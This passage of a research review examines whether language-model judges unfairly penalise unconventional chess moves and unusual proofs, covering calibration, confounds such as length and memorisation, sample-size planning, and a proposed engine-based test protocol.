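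The remedy also depends on this distinction. Raising the scores of unconventional actions can correct an irrational penalty, but it would do harm if the judge is calibrated. Adding 0.33 to every unconventional action would raise the good ones to 0.74, level with good conventional actions, but it would also raise the bad ones from an average of 0.15 to 0.48, above the 0.39 that bad conventional actions receive. A calibrated judge needs a better way to evaluate the action, such as more time to reason or a tool that can check it.

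A penalty for novelty can contain both judgment bias and judgment error, so the usual definition of bias in research on judges doesn't settle which question to ask. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates judgment bias, in which verdicts change with features irrelevant to the task, from judgment error, in which the judge lacks the knowledge or reasoning to assess quality. This distinction works for features such as emotional tone. Novelty, however, is often relevant because it helps to predict quality, and a judge relies on it most when it doesn't know enough to assess quality directly.

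### How the sample changes the answer

If an experimenter fills the four cells equally, half of the unconventional actions in the sample are good, although in the worked example only 20% are good outside the laboratory. A judge that still assumes 20% will look miscalibrated because its assumptions no longer fit the items, even though its reasoning hasn't changed. In this sample, 80% of the actions that make a favourable impression are good, whether they are conventional or unconventional, but the judge rates the unconventional ones 0.50 and the conventional ones 0.857.

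One way to deal with this is to tell the judge that half of the actions in each group are good. If the judge uses this fact correctly, its estimate becomes 0.80 after a favourable impression and 0.20 after an unfavourable one, and the mean for good actions is 0.68 in both groups. The penalty then disappears, because equal base rates are one of the two exceptions in the theorem. Any remaining penalty would show that the judge is not using the stated base rates or has more trouble assessing unconventional actions.

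Alternatively, the experimenter can leave the judge uninformed and weight the items to match the proportions of good and bad unconventional actions outside the test. Each good unconventional item gets a weight of $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$ and each bad one a weight of $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$. Good actions then again make up half the weight of the unconventional actions rated 0.50, as calibration requires.

The choice of weights depends on whose actions the judge will score. Most moves that human players almost never choose are bad, but a strong agent may play an unusual move because it has found that the move works. Suppose that 60% of such an agent's unconventional actions are good, but the judge still uses the 20% base rate that is correct for human players. Its average estimate for those actions will be 0.31, about half of what it should be. Researchers should therefore state which population of actions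 a calibration study represents, since a judge that passes for one agent may fail for a stronger one.

### Competence and the wording of the question

The experimenter needs to check that the judge is competent at the task before interpreting its scores. Otherwise, the absence of a novelty penalty could mean only that the judge scores at random, and a large penalty could mean that it cannot follow the chess position and is relying on how familiar a move looks.

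Nik Khah and Bahreini wrote down such a check before running it in their study of story judges. A judge passed if it preferred an intact story to the same words in random order in at least 80% of pairs, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval above 50%. Every judge passed when asked which story was "better", but every judge trained as an assistant failed when asked which was "more creative", and one chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. A test of novelty bias should therefore ask how good an action is, without mentioning creativity.

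In a test of novelty bias, only conventional actions should count towards the competence check. If judges had to rate plainly good unconventional actions as good to pass, a judge that severely penalised unconventional actions would fail, and the experimenter would exclude it even though it has the bias the test is designed to detect.

Even small changes in a prompt's wording can affect how well a judge performs. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026), where judges rated the novelty of research ideas, plausible edits to the prompt changed accuracy by more than 50 percentage points, and an edit that helped one model could push another below chance. The effect may differ in size when judges rate value instead, but it is still a good reason to fix the wording in advance and repeat the test with several versions.

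### Order, length and authorship

If the judge compares two actions at a time, it should see each pair in both orders. Researchers differ on how to score a pair when the judge's verdict changes with the order. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) count such a change as a mistake in *JudgeBench*, a set of 350 pairs of correct and incorrect answers. Chen and colleagues count it as a tie, and Nik Khah and Bahreini average the judge's probabilities. Counting it as a mistake is reasonable for measuring accuracy, but in a test of bias this would treat a judge's uncertainty about an unconventional action as a rejection, so a tie or an average is better.

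Length can confound the results because judges often prefer longer answers, and unusual solutions may be longer or shorter than standard ones. Zhou and colleagues kept only pairs in which the worse answer was at most twice as long as the better one, except when they were studying length itself. Alternatively, a regression can control for length. In the experiment by Moon and colleagues, judges became more lenient as variable names grew longer, so some of the effect of the random names may have come from their length rather than their strangeness.

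Authorship can also differ between cells. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reports that judges score their own writing higher than other texts that people consider equally good. If the judge's own model family wrote the conventional solutions and people wrote the unusual ones, this preference would look like a novelty penalty. Tan and colleagues avoided the problem by taking both answers in each pair from one model. They sampled several answers to each question and kept the questions that had at least one correct and one incorrect answer. An experimenter could also sort the samples by method, so that one model supplies the solutions for all four cells. The judge should be a different model, because Tan and colleagues warn that questions selected this way may be especially hard for the model that answered them.

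### Difficulty

Research on self-preference shows how much item difficulty can contribute to an apparent bias. Several studies had measured how often a judge preferred its own wrong answer to a better one. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) repeated four of these studies and added a comparison in which another model's wrong answer to the same question replaced the judge's own. A judge that favoured itself would prefer the substitute less often than its own wrong answer.

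On average, the substitutes accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. In a reading-comprehension test, for example, one Qwen model gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 30.0%. Subtracting the probability it gave to other models' wrong answers left −6.5%, so it rated its own slightly lower. Most of the apparent self-preference came from the judge's difficulty with the questions. The remaining bias was statistically significant in half of the experiments.

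A study of novelty can use the same approach by comparing good unconventional actions with good conventional ones that are equally hard to assess. Difficulty has to be measured independently of the judge. If researchers defined hard items as those the judge gets wrong, they would match unconventional actions that the judge penalised with conventional actions that it also rejected, and the penalty would not show up in the results. In chess, they could measure difficulty by how many moves ahead an engine has to search before its evaluation settles.

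Models that solve more problems are also better judges. Chen and colleagues report correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 between the two abilities across three kinds of task. But a judge's ability to solve a problem may not be a good measure of whether it can follow an unconventional solution, because the judge usually solves the problem by a conventional method.

### Memorised examples

AlphaGo's move 37 would be a poor test item. Any current judge's training data probably includes many descriptions of the move as brilliant, so the judge could give it a high score from memory. Unusual actions rarely become famous unless they work, so memory mainly raises the scores of effective unconventional actions, which hides a penalty against them.

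The remedy is to use recent or newly generated items, which the judge is less likely to have seen in training. Tan and colleagues took many of their questions from collections that regularly add new problems for this reason, but those questions are now old enough that newer judges may have trained on them. In chess, an experimenter can generate unlimited new positions by playing random legal moves, but Maia's novelty scores are less reliable in positions that people would never reach. Games played after the judge's training ended are a better source if there are enough of them.

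### Changing only the presentation

Showing the judge the same action twice and changing only its presentation establishes cause better than adding controls, which cannot rule out a difference that nobody thought to measure. The action's true value is the same both times, so it cannot explain a difference in the scores.

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the general form of the test. The experimenter compares the judge's output on the original prompt, $y = \text{LLM}(P)$, with its output on a changed prompt, $\hat{y} = \text{LLM}(\hat{P})$. The change must not affect the answer's correctness but must be large enough to expose a bias. Examples include making an answer longer and adding a fake citation. The paper covers 12 types of bias, as do Zhou and colleagues, but neither list includes novelty. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) applies the method to code by leaving the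 program unchanged and attaching, for example, a confident explanation with a subtle flaw.

For proofs and programs, the verified paraphrases described earlier would test for a penalty on unusual wording. Chess needs no paraphrases, because the board can be mirrored or rotated. These changes can make a position look unfamiliar, but they leave its value unchanged if there are no pawns and no castling. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) used them to test chess programs. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave similar tests to six language models, keeping only pairs of positions that an engine scored about equally. The models were very inconsistent. When the board was rotated, none of them scored the two positions within three pawns of each other in more than 10.6% of pairs. This is evidence that the models' scores are unstable, but it doesn't show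 a penalty on unfamiliar positions. That would require scores to fall on average when a position became less familiar.

Counting verdict changes in only one direction can create the same confusion. Zhou and colleagues report that their changes turned 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts (about 10%) into wrong ones, and 291 wrong verdicts into correct ones. The net loss was 93 of 4,504 verdicts, or about 2%. They used McNemar's test, which checks whether the two counts differ by more than expected by chance. For this judge they did, but the bias was much smaller than the 10% figure suggests.

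The test can also keep the action and its wording fixed and change only a label, for example by telling the judge that 1% or 40% of players choose the move. This isolates the effect of being told that an action is rare, but does not show that the effect is unreasonable. In the worked example, a judge with a favourable impression of an action should lower its estimate from 0.857 to 0.50 when told that the action is unconventional. Only the calibration test can show whether a judge lowers its estimate too far.

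Presentation changes also cannot isolate strategy, so evidence about unusual strategies still has to come from pairs matched on value and difficulty.

### How many items are needed?

Suppose a judge rejects 30% of good unconventional actions and 20% of good conventional ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting this gap at the usual 5% significance level, the experimenter needs $n$ good items in each group, where

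$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

With $p_1 = 0.30$, $p_2 = 0.20$ and their average $\bar{p} = 0.25$, the result is about 293 per group. Detecting a difference between 25% and 20% requires about 1,094 per group. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language-model evaluations, uses a similar approximation to plan sample sizes.

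The formula assumes that the items are independent, but several moves from one chess position share whatever makes that position easy or hard. If each position supplies $m$ items whose outcomes correlate at $\rho$, the required number of items grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With four good conventional and four good unconventional moves per position, and a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the requirement rises from 293 to about 469 items per group. Ignoring the correlation makes results look more certain than they are. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small.

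Two actions from the same position share its difficulty, so comparing them within pairs can make a bias easier to detect. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question instead of comparing their averages, and the same reasoning applies here. Suppose the judge rejects only the unconventional action in 15% of matched pairs, rejects only the conventional one in 5%, and treats both alike in the rest. The gap is still 10 percentage points, but about 155 pairs are enough to detect it.

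Good unconventional actions will usually be the hardest to find. If only 20% of unconventional candidates are good, finding 293 good ones requires establishing the true value of about 1,465 candidates. More will be needed if some are discarded because the judge may have memorised them or because there is no conventional action to match them with.

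## What can engine-evaluated chess positions show?

The test needs two numbers that are available for chess moves: an engine's value for each move and Maia's estimate of how often people would play it. Nobody appears to have combined the two to test a language-model judge, but two studies come close. One examines moves that players call brilliant, and the other compares language models' comments on moves with an engine's evaluations.

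### From centipawns to win probability

Engines score positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A score of +100 means a player's advantage is worth about one extra pawn, although it may come from a safer king or more active pieces. A move's centipawn loss is the gap between its score and the best move's.

A centipawn score is not a probability, as Hu and colleagues point out in their study of rotated boards, and the same loss can matter a great deal or hardly at all. Giving up a pawn's worth of advantage in a level game may turn a draw into a loss, but a player who is ten pawns ahead will almost certainly win either way. The chess website Lichess therefore converts the score $c$, taken from the point of view of the player making the move, into a win probability:

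$$\text{Win\%} = 50 + 50\left(\frac{2}{1+\exp(-0.00368208\,c)} - 1\right)$$

The table shows what a loss of 100 centipawns costs at different starting scores.

| Score before | Win% before | Win% after losing 100 centipawns | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 40.9 | 9.1 |
| +300 | 75.1 | 67.6 | 7.5 |
| +500 | 86.3 | 81.3 | 5.0 |
| +1000 | 97.5 | 96.5 | 1.1 |

Without converting centipawns to win probability, an experimenter could blame a judge for giving nearly equal scores to two moves that win almost equally often. The conversion also affects which moves count as equally good. A margin of 2 points of win probability is about 22 centipawns in a level position and about 167 at +1000 centipawns.

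The formula gives a level position 50%, although many level games end in draws, so the result is best read as an expected score in which a draw counts as half a win. Lichess uses this score to label errors. A move that lowers it by more than 10 percentage points is an inaccuracy, by more than 20 a mistake, and by more than 30 a blunder. From a level position, these limits correspond to losses of about 110, 230 and 377 centipawns.

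Researchers differ on how far to trust engine evaluations. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, say that the evaluations can serve as an oracle if the search is long enough. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) treats them as a robust heuristic for catching language models' errors but does not call them ground truth. The disagreement hardly matters for blunders, but it does matter for a margin of 2 points, because the engine's settings alone can change a score by that much. An experimenter should therefore state the engine's version and search depth, and confirm close pairs with a deeper search.

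### Moves that people call brilliant

The annotators' "!!" is useful for finding strong moves whose point is hard to see, although it is a poor novelty score. In *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess*, Zaidi and Guerzhoy (2024) tried to predict which moves receive a "!!". They found 820 moves that users had marked as brilliant in the 624 most popular sets of annotated games on Lichess, which contained 8,574 games. They compared these with moves marked with a single "!", meaning good, and moves with other non-negative annotations.

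Zaidi and Guerzhoy analysed each move with two versions of Leela Chess Zero, a leading engine. One version used a network trained by playing against itself. The other used a Maia network trained on the games of people rated about 1900, making it weaker but more human-like. Each version searched the position before the move five times, examining 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 positions. The ten searches yielded 3,980 features for every move, including the estimated chance of winning, the number of promising alternatives and the width of the search tree at each depth. They then trained a neural network to predict the label from these features.

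The network reached 79% accuracy on a measure where guessing scores 50%. A simpler model given only the strong engine's win estimates reached 61%, so people do not call a move brilliant merely because it is strong. The network recognised 71% of brilliant moves and correctly rejected 85% of the others. If half of all moves were brilliant, 83% of the moves it labelled brilliant would be correctly labelled. But only 76 of the 406 moves in the held-out test set were brilliant, and at that rate the figure would be about half.

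The win estimates are more relevant to judges. After examining only 10 positions, both versions of the engine gave brilliant moves low estimates. With more search, the strong version rated them above the other moves. The Maia version's estimates stayed much lower than the strong version's, even though it searched just as many positions.

To see whether their network relied on this, Zaidi and Guerzhoy replaced Maia's win estimate after each move with the lowest possible value and changed nothing else. The network's brilliance score rose by an average of 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. Among moves that the strong engine rates equally, the network is thus more likely to classify a move as brilliant if Maia, the weaker engine, rates it lower. The effect was statistically clear across 4,057 moves but small, and the network had trained on most of those moves.

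This implies that a weaker evaluator undervalues the moves people admire most. The result partly reflects how the sample was chosen, because annotators give "!!" to moves whose merits are hard to see, and a less skilled evaluator should miss more of those merits. The study also excluded moves with negative annotations, so it can't show how the weaker engine rates unusual moves that deserve a low rating.

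No language model acted as a judge in this study, but it suggests that a judge that evaluates positions about as well as the Maia version will score brilliant moves too low, even if it has no bias against unusual play.

### What language models write about good and bad moves

In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) studied chess commentary by language models. They mainly wanted to know whether the commentary was true, but they also compared each comment's stance toward the move with an engine's label. That comparison makes theirs the closest existing study to a test of judges on chess moves.

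The researchers gave six models a position and the move played, and asked them to explain the move to an intermediate player. The position was in FEN, a one-line text code that lists the pieces rank by rank. GPT-5.4 then classified each comment's stance toward the move as good, bad or inconclusive. To determine whether the move was actually good, the researchers used Stockfish and the Lichess limits. They counted a move as good if it lowered the player's win probability by at most 10 points and bad if it lowered it by more than 20. They dropped 60 moves in between because people often disagree with the engine there, which left 224 good moves and 41 bad ones. A comment on a good move passed unless it criticised the move, while a comment on a bad move had to criticise it.

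A model that never criticised a move would have been right 84.5% of the time, so Hebbar and colleagues report F1 instead of accuracy. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of criticised moves that were bad and the share of bad moves that the model criticised. The counts in the table follow from those two shares.

| Model | Good moves criticised (of 224) | Bad moves criticised (of 41) | F1 without tools | F1 with tools |
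|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34 (15%) | 5 (12%) | 12.5 | 97.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31 (14%) | 9 (22%) | 22.2 | 93.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | – | 22.2 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | – | – | 23.3 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 (29%) | 17 (41%) | 27.6 | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 (29%) | 27 (66%) | 40.9 | – |

(The percentages reported for Gemini and DeepSeek do not match any whole number out of 41, so their scores probably rest on fewer moves. The researchers did not run the Qwen models with tools.)

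Without tools, GPT-5.4 criticised good moves slightly more often than bad ones. A model that criticised every move would have scored 26.8, better than both GPT-5.4 and Claude. The Qwen models scored higher mainly because they criticised far more moves, including more than a quarter of the good ones.

The tools included Stockfish's evaluation, so the high scores in the last column show only that a model can report what an engine has found, not that it can judge a move. A judge in a test of novelty bias must work without the engine, or it will copy the true value.

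Hebbar and colleagues do not report whether the errors differ for unusual moves, and their sample would not settle the question. They took 75 moves from a textbook and 50 from games in the 2026 Candidates Tournament. The other 200 came from positions where Maia-2 predicted that players rated 2000 had more than a 10% chance of making a mistake. From each of these positions, they took the engine's best move and the mistake Maia-2 predicted.

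The totals fit exactly if all 41 bad moves are predicted human errors and the good moves are 100 engine choices, 75 textbook moves and 49 tournament moves. The sample would then contain no unusual blunders, only errors that people tend to make. If GPT-5.4 had judged moves by their familiarity, it might well have criticised some of the engine's choices and accepted the human errors. Its rates of 15% and 12% are consistent with this, but guessing would produce much the same rates.

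Hebbar and colleagues have released their benchmark, so getting a partial answer would take little work. Someone could use Maia-3 to calculate how rare each of the 224 good moves is and check whether the moves that models criticised were rarer than the rest. Because GPT-5.4 criticised only 34 moves and Claude only 31, this check would detect only a large difference.

In another experiment, they tested an earlier language-model judge that received an engine's analysis and a reference commentary along with the text to be scored. Among 264 comments in which at least half of the checkable claims were false, the judge gave 39.8% a score of 4 or more out of 5 for relevance. A judge in a chess test should therefore see only the move, because a fluent explanation could raise a bad move's score.

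### How well language models play and read positions

Not long ago, most language models would probably have failed a competence check in chess. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues found in *LLM CHESS* that many models could not reliably beat an opponent that chose legal moves at random. The strongest model they rated against an engine, OpenAI's o3 at its low reasoning setting, reached an Elo rating of about 758, far below a master's level of around 2000.

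Models have since improved a great deal. Bhaskar and colleagues played several of them against eight engines and placed the results on the Lichess scale, where the median grandmaster is rated 2730. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol 2071, each after 32 games at high reasoning effort. They also tested single moves, counting a move as a mistake if it lowered the win probability by 10 or more points. Gemini avoided a mistake in 89.0% of positions from ordinary games and 82.5% of tactical puzzles. Sol did so in 86.8% and 81.9%.

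The newest models have played too few rated games for their ratings to be precise. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, an online table, lists GPT-6 Astra at 1864 after 14 games at medium reasoning effort, with a likely range of 1661 to 2066. It lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 1783 after only four games, Gemini 4 Argon at 1758 at low effort, and the Maia network for players rated 1900 at 1816. These models seem to play at about the level of the weaker evaluator in Zaidi and Guerzhoy's study, though they might do better with more reasoning. They should see most blunders but may well fail to see why a deep sacrifice works.

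Gemini 3.1 Pro plays well but scored only 22.2 at telling good moves from bad in the commentary study. The conditions probably explain much of the difference. Bhaskar and colleagues let it reason at length, while Hebbar and colleagues limited each model to 2,048 tokens and asked for an explanation rather than an evaluation. The scores from Hebbar and colleagues therefore understate what current models could do as judges. An experimenter also has to check a model's competence under the same conditions as the main test, because a rating earned under different conditions may not carry over.

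Playing strength is a poor substitute for this check because a model can get better at choosing moves while getting worse at rating them. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to analyse positions and state a win rate for each candidate move. When they rewarded it only for choosing the best move, it found that move in 53% of positions instead of 21%, but the average error in its stated win rates rose from 31 to 45 percentage points. When they also rewarded accurate analysis, the model chose moves just as well and the error fell to 22 points.

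Puzzle scores can also mislead. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained a tiny model only on positions paired with their best moves. It found the right move in 84.6% of positions from checkmate puzzles, compared with 27.9% for a chess-trained language model more than a hundred times its size. Tang concludes that pattern-matching largely explains the strong benchmark results of chess-trained models. Puzzles pose a further problem for research on novelty. Their solutions often involve sacrifices, so a judge that recognised a position as a puzzle could score a move highly because it is surprising, without working out why it wins.

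A judge's written reasons are also weak evidence of why it gave a score. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) tests whether models explain an engine's moves with ideas that carry over to other positions. With direct prompting, Claude Fable 5 scored 3.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol 6.2%, and the explanations often relied on surface features of the position. Establishing that rarity lowered a move's score requires comparing scores across many moves, even if the judge called the move "unnatural" when marking it down.

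### A protocol for testing chess judges

The tools for a direct test all exist, and the following design would use them.

The experimenter runs a strong engine on positions from ordinary games played after the judge's training ended, and keeps those where the best move gives a win probability between 25% and 75%. From each position, the experimenter takes two moves that are close to the best and within 2 percentage points of each other in win probability. Outside the 25% to 75% range, two moves that meet this margin could differ greatly in centipawns. Maia-3, set to a stated player rating, should give one of the moves at least a 20% probability of being played and the other at most 1%.

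Moves of nearly equal value are easy to find. Bhaskar and colleagues assembled 1,000 positions in which at least five moves came within 3 points of the best one. Pairs that also differ greatly in popularity will be harder to find. Many of these pairs will come from quiet positions where the rare move does no harm but people have no reason to play it. The experimenter should also look for rare moves that give up material or retreat an active piece, and analyse them separately, since they are closer to what people mean by an unconventional idea.

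The sample also needs bad moves, ideally from the same positions: a common mistake and an unusual blunder that each cost more than 20 points. Hebbar and colleagues' use of Maia-2 provides a way to find the common mistakes. Unusual blunders are plentiful, because most legal moves in a typical position are both rare and bad. The experimenter should choose one that costs about as much as the common mistake, since even a weak judge will notice a queen left to be taken for nothing. Hypothetical numbers for one position might look like this:

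| Move | Engine score | Win% | Human frequency | Novelty (nats) | Judge's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, conventional | +30 | 52.8 | 35% | 1.05 | 55 |
| Good, unconventional | +20 | 51.8 | 1% | 4.61 | 46 |
| Bad, conventional | −230 | 30.0 | 15% | 1.90 | 40 |
| Bad, unconventional | −240 | 29.2 | 0.5% | 5.30 | 32 |

The judge sees one move at a time and gives an expected score from 0 to 100 for the player who made it, counting a draw as half a win. The score assumes strong play by both sides, because a sound sacrifice is worth less to players who will miss the follow-up. Without that assumption, a judge might give a low score that is right for club players but wrong by the engine's standard.

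The board's format needs testing in advance. Kolasani and colleagues found that one model's results against a random player improved by more than 15% when the board appeared in a different notation. A weak model can also struggle to read a position given only in FEN. When Hebbar and colleagues let Qwen3-32B reason before answering, in 31 of 50 trials it used all 2,048 of its tokens without producing a comment. In the example they print, it was still trying to work out which pieces stood on one rank. Adding a plain list of pieces and squares to the FEN code and raising the token limit should reduce such failures.

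A list of legal moves may do more harm than good. *ChessArena* (2025) reports that models played better overall with such a list, but often picked a move without analysing the position. A judge assessing one named move does not need the list. It could instead have tools that report where pieces stand, what they attack and the position after a sequence of moves, as long as no tool returns an engine's evaluation. This would reduce errors in reading the board and leave the evaluation to the judge.

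For the competence check, *ChessQA* (2025) has a ready-made task in which a model chooses a position's score from −400, −200, 0, 200 and 400 centipawns. Neighbouring options differ by 14 to 18 percentage points in win probability, so a judge that passes can recognise large differences but not necessarily small ones. The judge should then show that it rates good conventional moves above bad conventional ones in, say, 80% of the positions that have both.

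Regressing the judge's estimate on win probability and novelty gives the penalty per nat of novelty. In the example, the judge rates the good unconventional move 9 points below the conventional one, although the engine puts them only 1 point apart. Dividing the remaining 8 points by 3.56 nats gives a little over 2 points per nat. The bad moves give almost the same figure, so this judge marks down rare moves whether or not they are good. If only the good pair showed a gap, the judge would more likely be failing to recognize when a rare move is good.

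A second round can help distinguish a penalty for rarity from a failure to calculate. The experimenter shows the judge each move again, followed by the engine's main line (the sequence of best replies it expects from both sides) but without a score. If the gap between the judge's ratings of the two good moves closes, the judge had probably missed the follow-up. If the gap persists, difficulty is a less likely explanation. For the first round, the experimenter could measure difficulty using Zaidi and Guerzhoy's series of searches, which range from 10 to 100,000 positions.

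The number of pairs needed depends on how noisy the judge's estimates are. Suppose they are off by 22 points on average, as in the best version of Qwen3-8B that Kim, Wang and colleagues trained. If the errors are normally distributed and independent between the two moves, the difference within a pair has a standard deviation of about 39 points. Detecting an average penalty of 5 points with 80% power takes about 470 pairs, and detecting one of 2 points takes about 2,900. A more accurate judge would need fewer pairs, as would one whose errors were similar for both moves in a position.

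## Do judges reject correct proofs and puzzle solutions that take an unusual route?

A chess engine gives every move a value, but a proof or puzzle solution is usually just right or wrong. A bias against unusual methods would therefore appear as a higher rejection rate for correct solutions that use them. Some evidence suggests that this sometimes happens, but the error rates in the studies below combine common and uncommon methods, so the size of any penalty is unknown. There is much stronger evidence that judges of mathematics are too lenient overall.

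### How researchers establish that a solution is correct

The easiest way to check a solution is to compare its final answer with a known one. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) did this for eight collections of questions in mathematics, science and everyday reasoning, using a program to extract each answer. For competition mathematics, the program uses algebra software that treats $(x+1)^2$ and $x^2+2x+1$ as the same answer. Because this check ignores the route, it accepts unusual derivations that reach the right answer, but also faulty ones that reach it by luck or a shortcut.

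Many proofs have no final answer to compare, so someone has to read them. For *QEDBench*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) recruited 48 experts, who spent more than 1,000 hours grading university-level proofs. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked the final answers to research-level problems and then read the derivations.

The strongest guarantee comes from a formal proof. Lean, the best-known system for writing them, is a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. Here are two Lean proofs that the order of addition doesn't matter:

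```
theorem swap₁ (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
theorem swap₂ (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by omega
```

The first proof cites a theorem from Lean's library, and the second calls an automatic procedure for arithmetic. The kernel accepts both, and it would also accept a much stranger proof if every step followed. Gonzalez and colleagues point out that formal proofs are expensive to write, which keeps collections of them small.

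None of the studies in this section relies on Lean for its true values. *LogicGraph*, by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), comes closest. It uses logic puzzles, and a language model translates each solution step into symbols for Prover9, an automatic theorem prover, to check.

| Study | What the judge assesses | Source of the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Laddha and colleagues | Solutions to questions with a known answer | Program compares the final answer |
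| Son and colleagues | Solutions to research-level problems | Final answer, then a person reads the derivation |
| Gonzalez and colleagues | University-level proofs | Expert graders |
| Wu and colleagues | Derivations in logic puzzles | Prover9 checks each translated step |

The source of the reference grades matters especially for unusual solutions, because expert graders may share the bias being tested for. If an expert and a judge both wrongly reject the same unusual proof, the judge is counted as correct. Gonzalez and colleagues told their graders to give full credit to any complete proof, even if it differed from the reference solution. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers acknowledge that they may still have undercounted valid non-standard proofs.

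### Judges mostly err by accepting wrong work

Laddha and colleagues tested 16 small open models, with at most 14 billion parameters each, as judges of 64,824 solutions. The solutions came from Qwen2.5-32B and the weaker LLaMA-3.1-8B, which was also one of the judges. Each judge received the question, a reference and the solution, and classified the solution as correct or incorrect. In the quick version, the prompt told the judge to focus only on the final answer, and the verdict was limited to ten tokens. In the longer version, the judge could reason for up to 8,192 tokens.

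The best judge, Phi-4, agreed with the answer key 89.55% of the time when giving quick verdicts. Roughly 60 to 65% of the top three judges' errors on quick verdicts came from accepting wrong solutions. Phi-4 made about 6,770 errors, so if that share applies to it, it wrongly accepted 4,060 to 4,400 solutions and wrongly rejected 2,370 to 2,710.

These shares understate the leniency if most of the solutions were correct. If 80% were, for example, Phi-4 would have accepted about a third of the wrong solutions and rejected only about 5% of the correct ones.

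The labels may account for some of the apparent leniency, however. The checking program marks a solution wrong if it can't find a final answer in it, so a judge that finds the answer and accepts it is counted as wrong. This may have affected the results on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions in an easy and a challenging version. The judge is given the correct option and only needs to see whether the solution chose it, yet the top three judges all scored about 88% on both versions. Mislabelled solutions would produce this pattern, although Laddha and colleagues attribute the similarity of their best judges to shared mistakes and expect the program to mislabel only a small fraction of problems.

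Expert grading, which doesn't rely on a program to find the answer, supports the same overall conclusion. Gonzalez and colleagues had five models attempt 272 problems, producing more than 1,300 proofs. Experts scored each proof from 0 to 1, and then seven judge models did too. A score of 0.9 or more counted as a pass. The table shows three of the judges. Figures marked ≈ are calculated from the other figures and the experts' pass rate of 67.7%.

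| Judge | All proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Sound proofs failed | Acceptances as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | ≈ 2% | ≈ 94% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | ≈ 9% | ≈ 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | ≈ 61% |

Even DeepSeek-V3, which rejected more correct proofs than any other judge, erred mostly by accepting flawed ones. All these judges are older models, and current ones may do better.

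Gonzalez and colleagues also cite several studies in which human graders found that language models often overrated proofs of olympiad problems. They describe two grading systems as more successful. ProofBench uses judges trained for the task, RefGrader uses a sequence of model calls, and both agree closely with human graders on competition proofs. Both systems could still penalize unusual methods, since competition proofs that use them may be too few to affect the overall agreement.

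### Leniency and a penalty can coexist

A judge that accepts too much wrong work may still reject unusual correct work more often than ordinary correct work. Suppose a judge assesses 1,000 solutions with these results:

| Solutions | Number | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, conventional | 650 | 13 rejected (2%) |
| Correct, unconventional | 50 | 10 rejected (20%) |
| Wrong | 300 | 39 accepted (13%) |

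The judge is right in 93.8% of its 1,000 verdicts. Of its 62 errors, 63% are acceptances of incorrect solutions, about the share that Laddha and colleagues found. But the judge is ten times as likely to reject a correct solution if the method is unconventional. This penalty hardly affects the totals because it accounts for only ten verdicts.

Both kinds of error could come from judging a solution by how closely it resembles a typical correct one, which would lead a judge to accept wrong work that reads well and reject correct work that reads strangely. There is some evidence that judges accept wrong work for this reason. When Laddha and colleagues let one small judge, Qwen2.5-3B, reason at length instead of giving a quick verdict, its accuracy on competition problems fell from 91.3% to 79.5%. Its errors in mathematics were concentrated on solutions with partly correct reasoning but a wrong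 final answer. The judge followed the plausible steps to the wrong verdict even though it had the reference throughout. A later section covers whether judges also prefer text merely because it is familiar.

A judge's strictness can also vary independently of any penalty for unusual solutions. Laddha and colleagues instructed judges to be strict or lenient. The strict instruction reduced Phi-4-mini's accuracy from 87.6% to 75.7% when the model reasoned at length, because it began to doubt correct answers. The lenient instruction reduced LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy from 86.8% to 76.6% when the model gave quick verdicts, because it began to accept wrong answers. An experimenter who tests a judge under only one such instruction could miss a penalty that appears under another.

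### Correct work that judges marked down

Laddha and colleagues make the most direct remark about unusual methods in their error analysis. They write that on competition mathematics their best judges "occasionally" rejected correct solutions with uncommon notation or non-standard derivations, but they give no count. Such rejections can't have been common, because the top three judges made errors on only 6 to 8% of the solutions to these problems, and some of those errors were accepting incorrect solutions. But without knowing how many correct solutions were non-standard, we can't tell whether judges rejected 3% of them or 30%.

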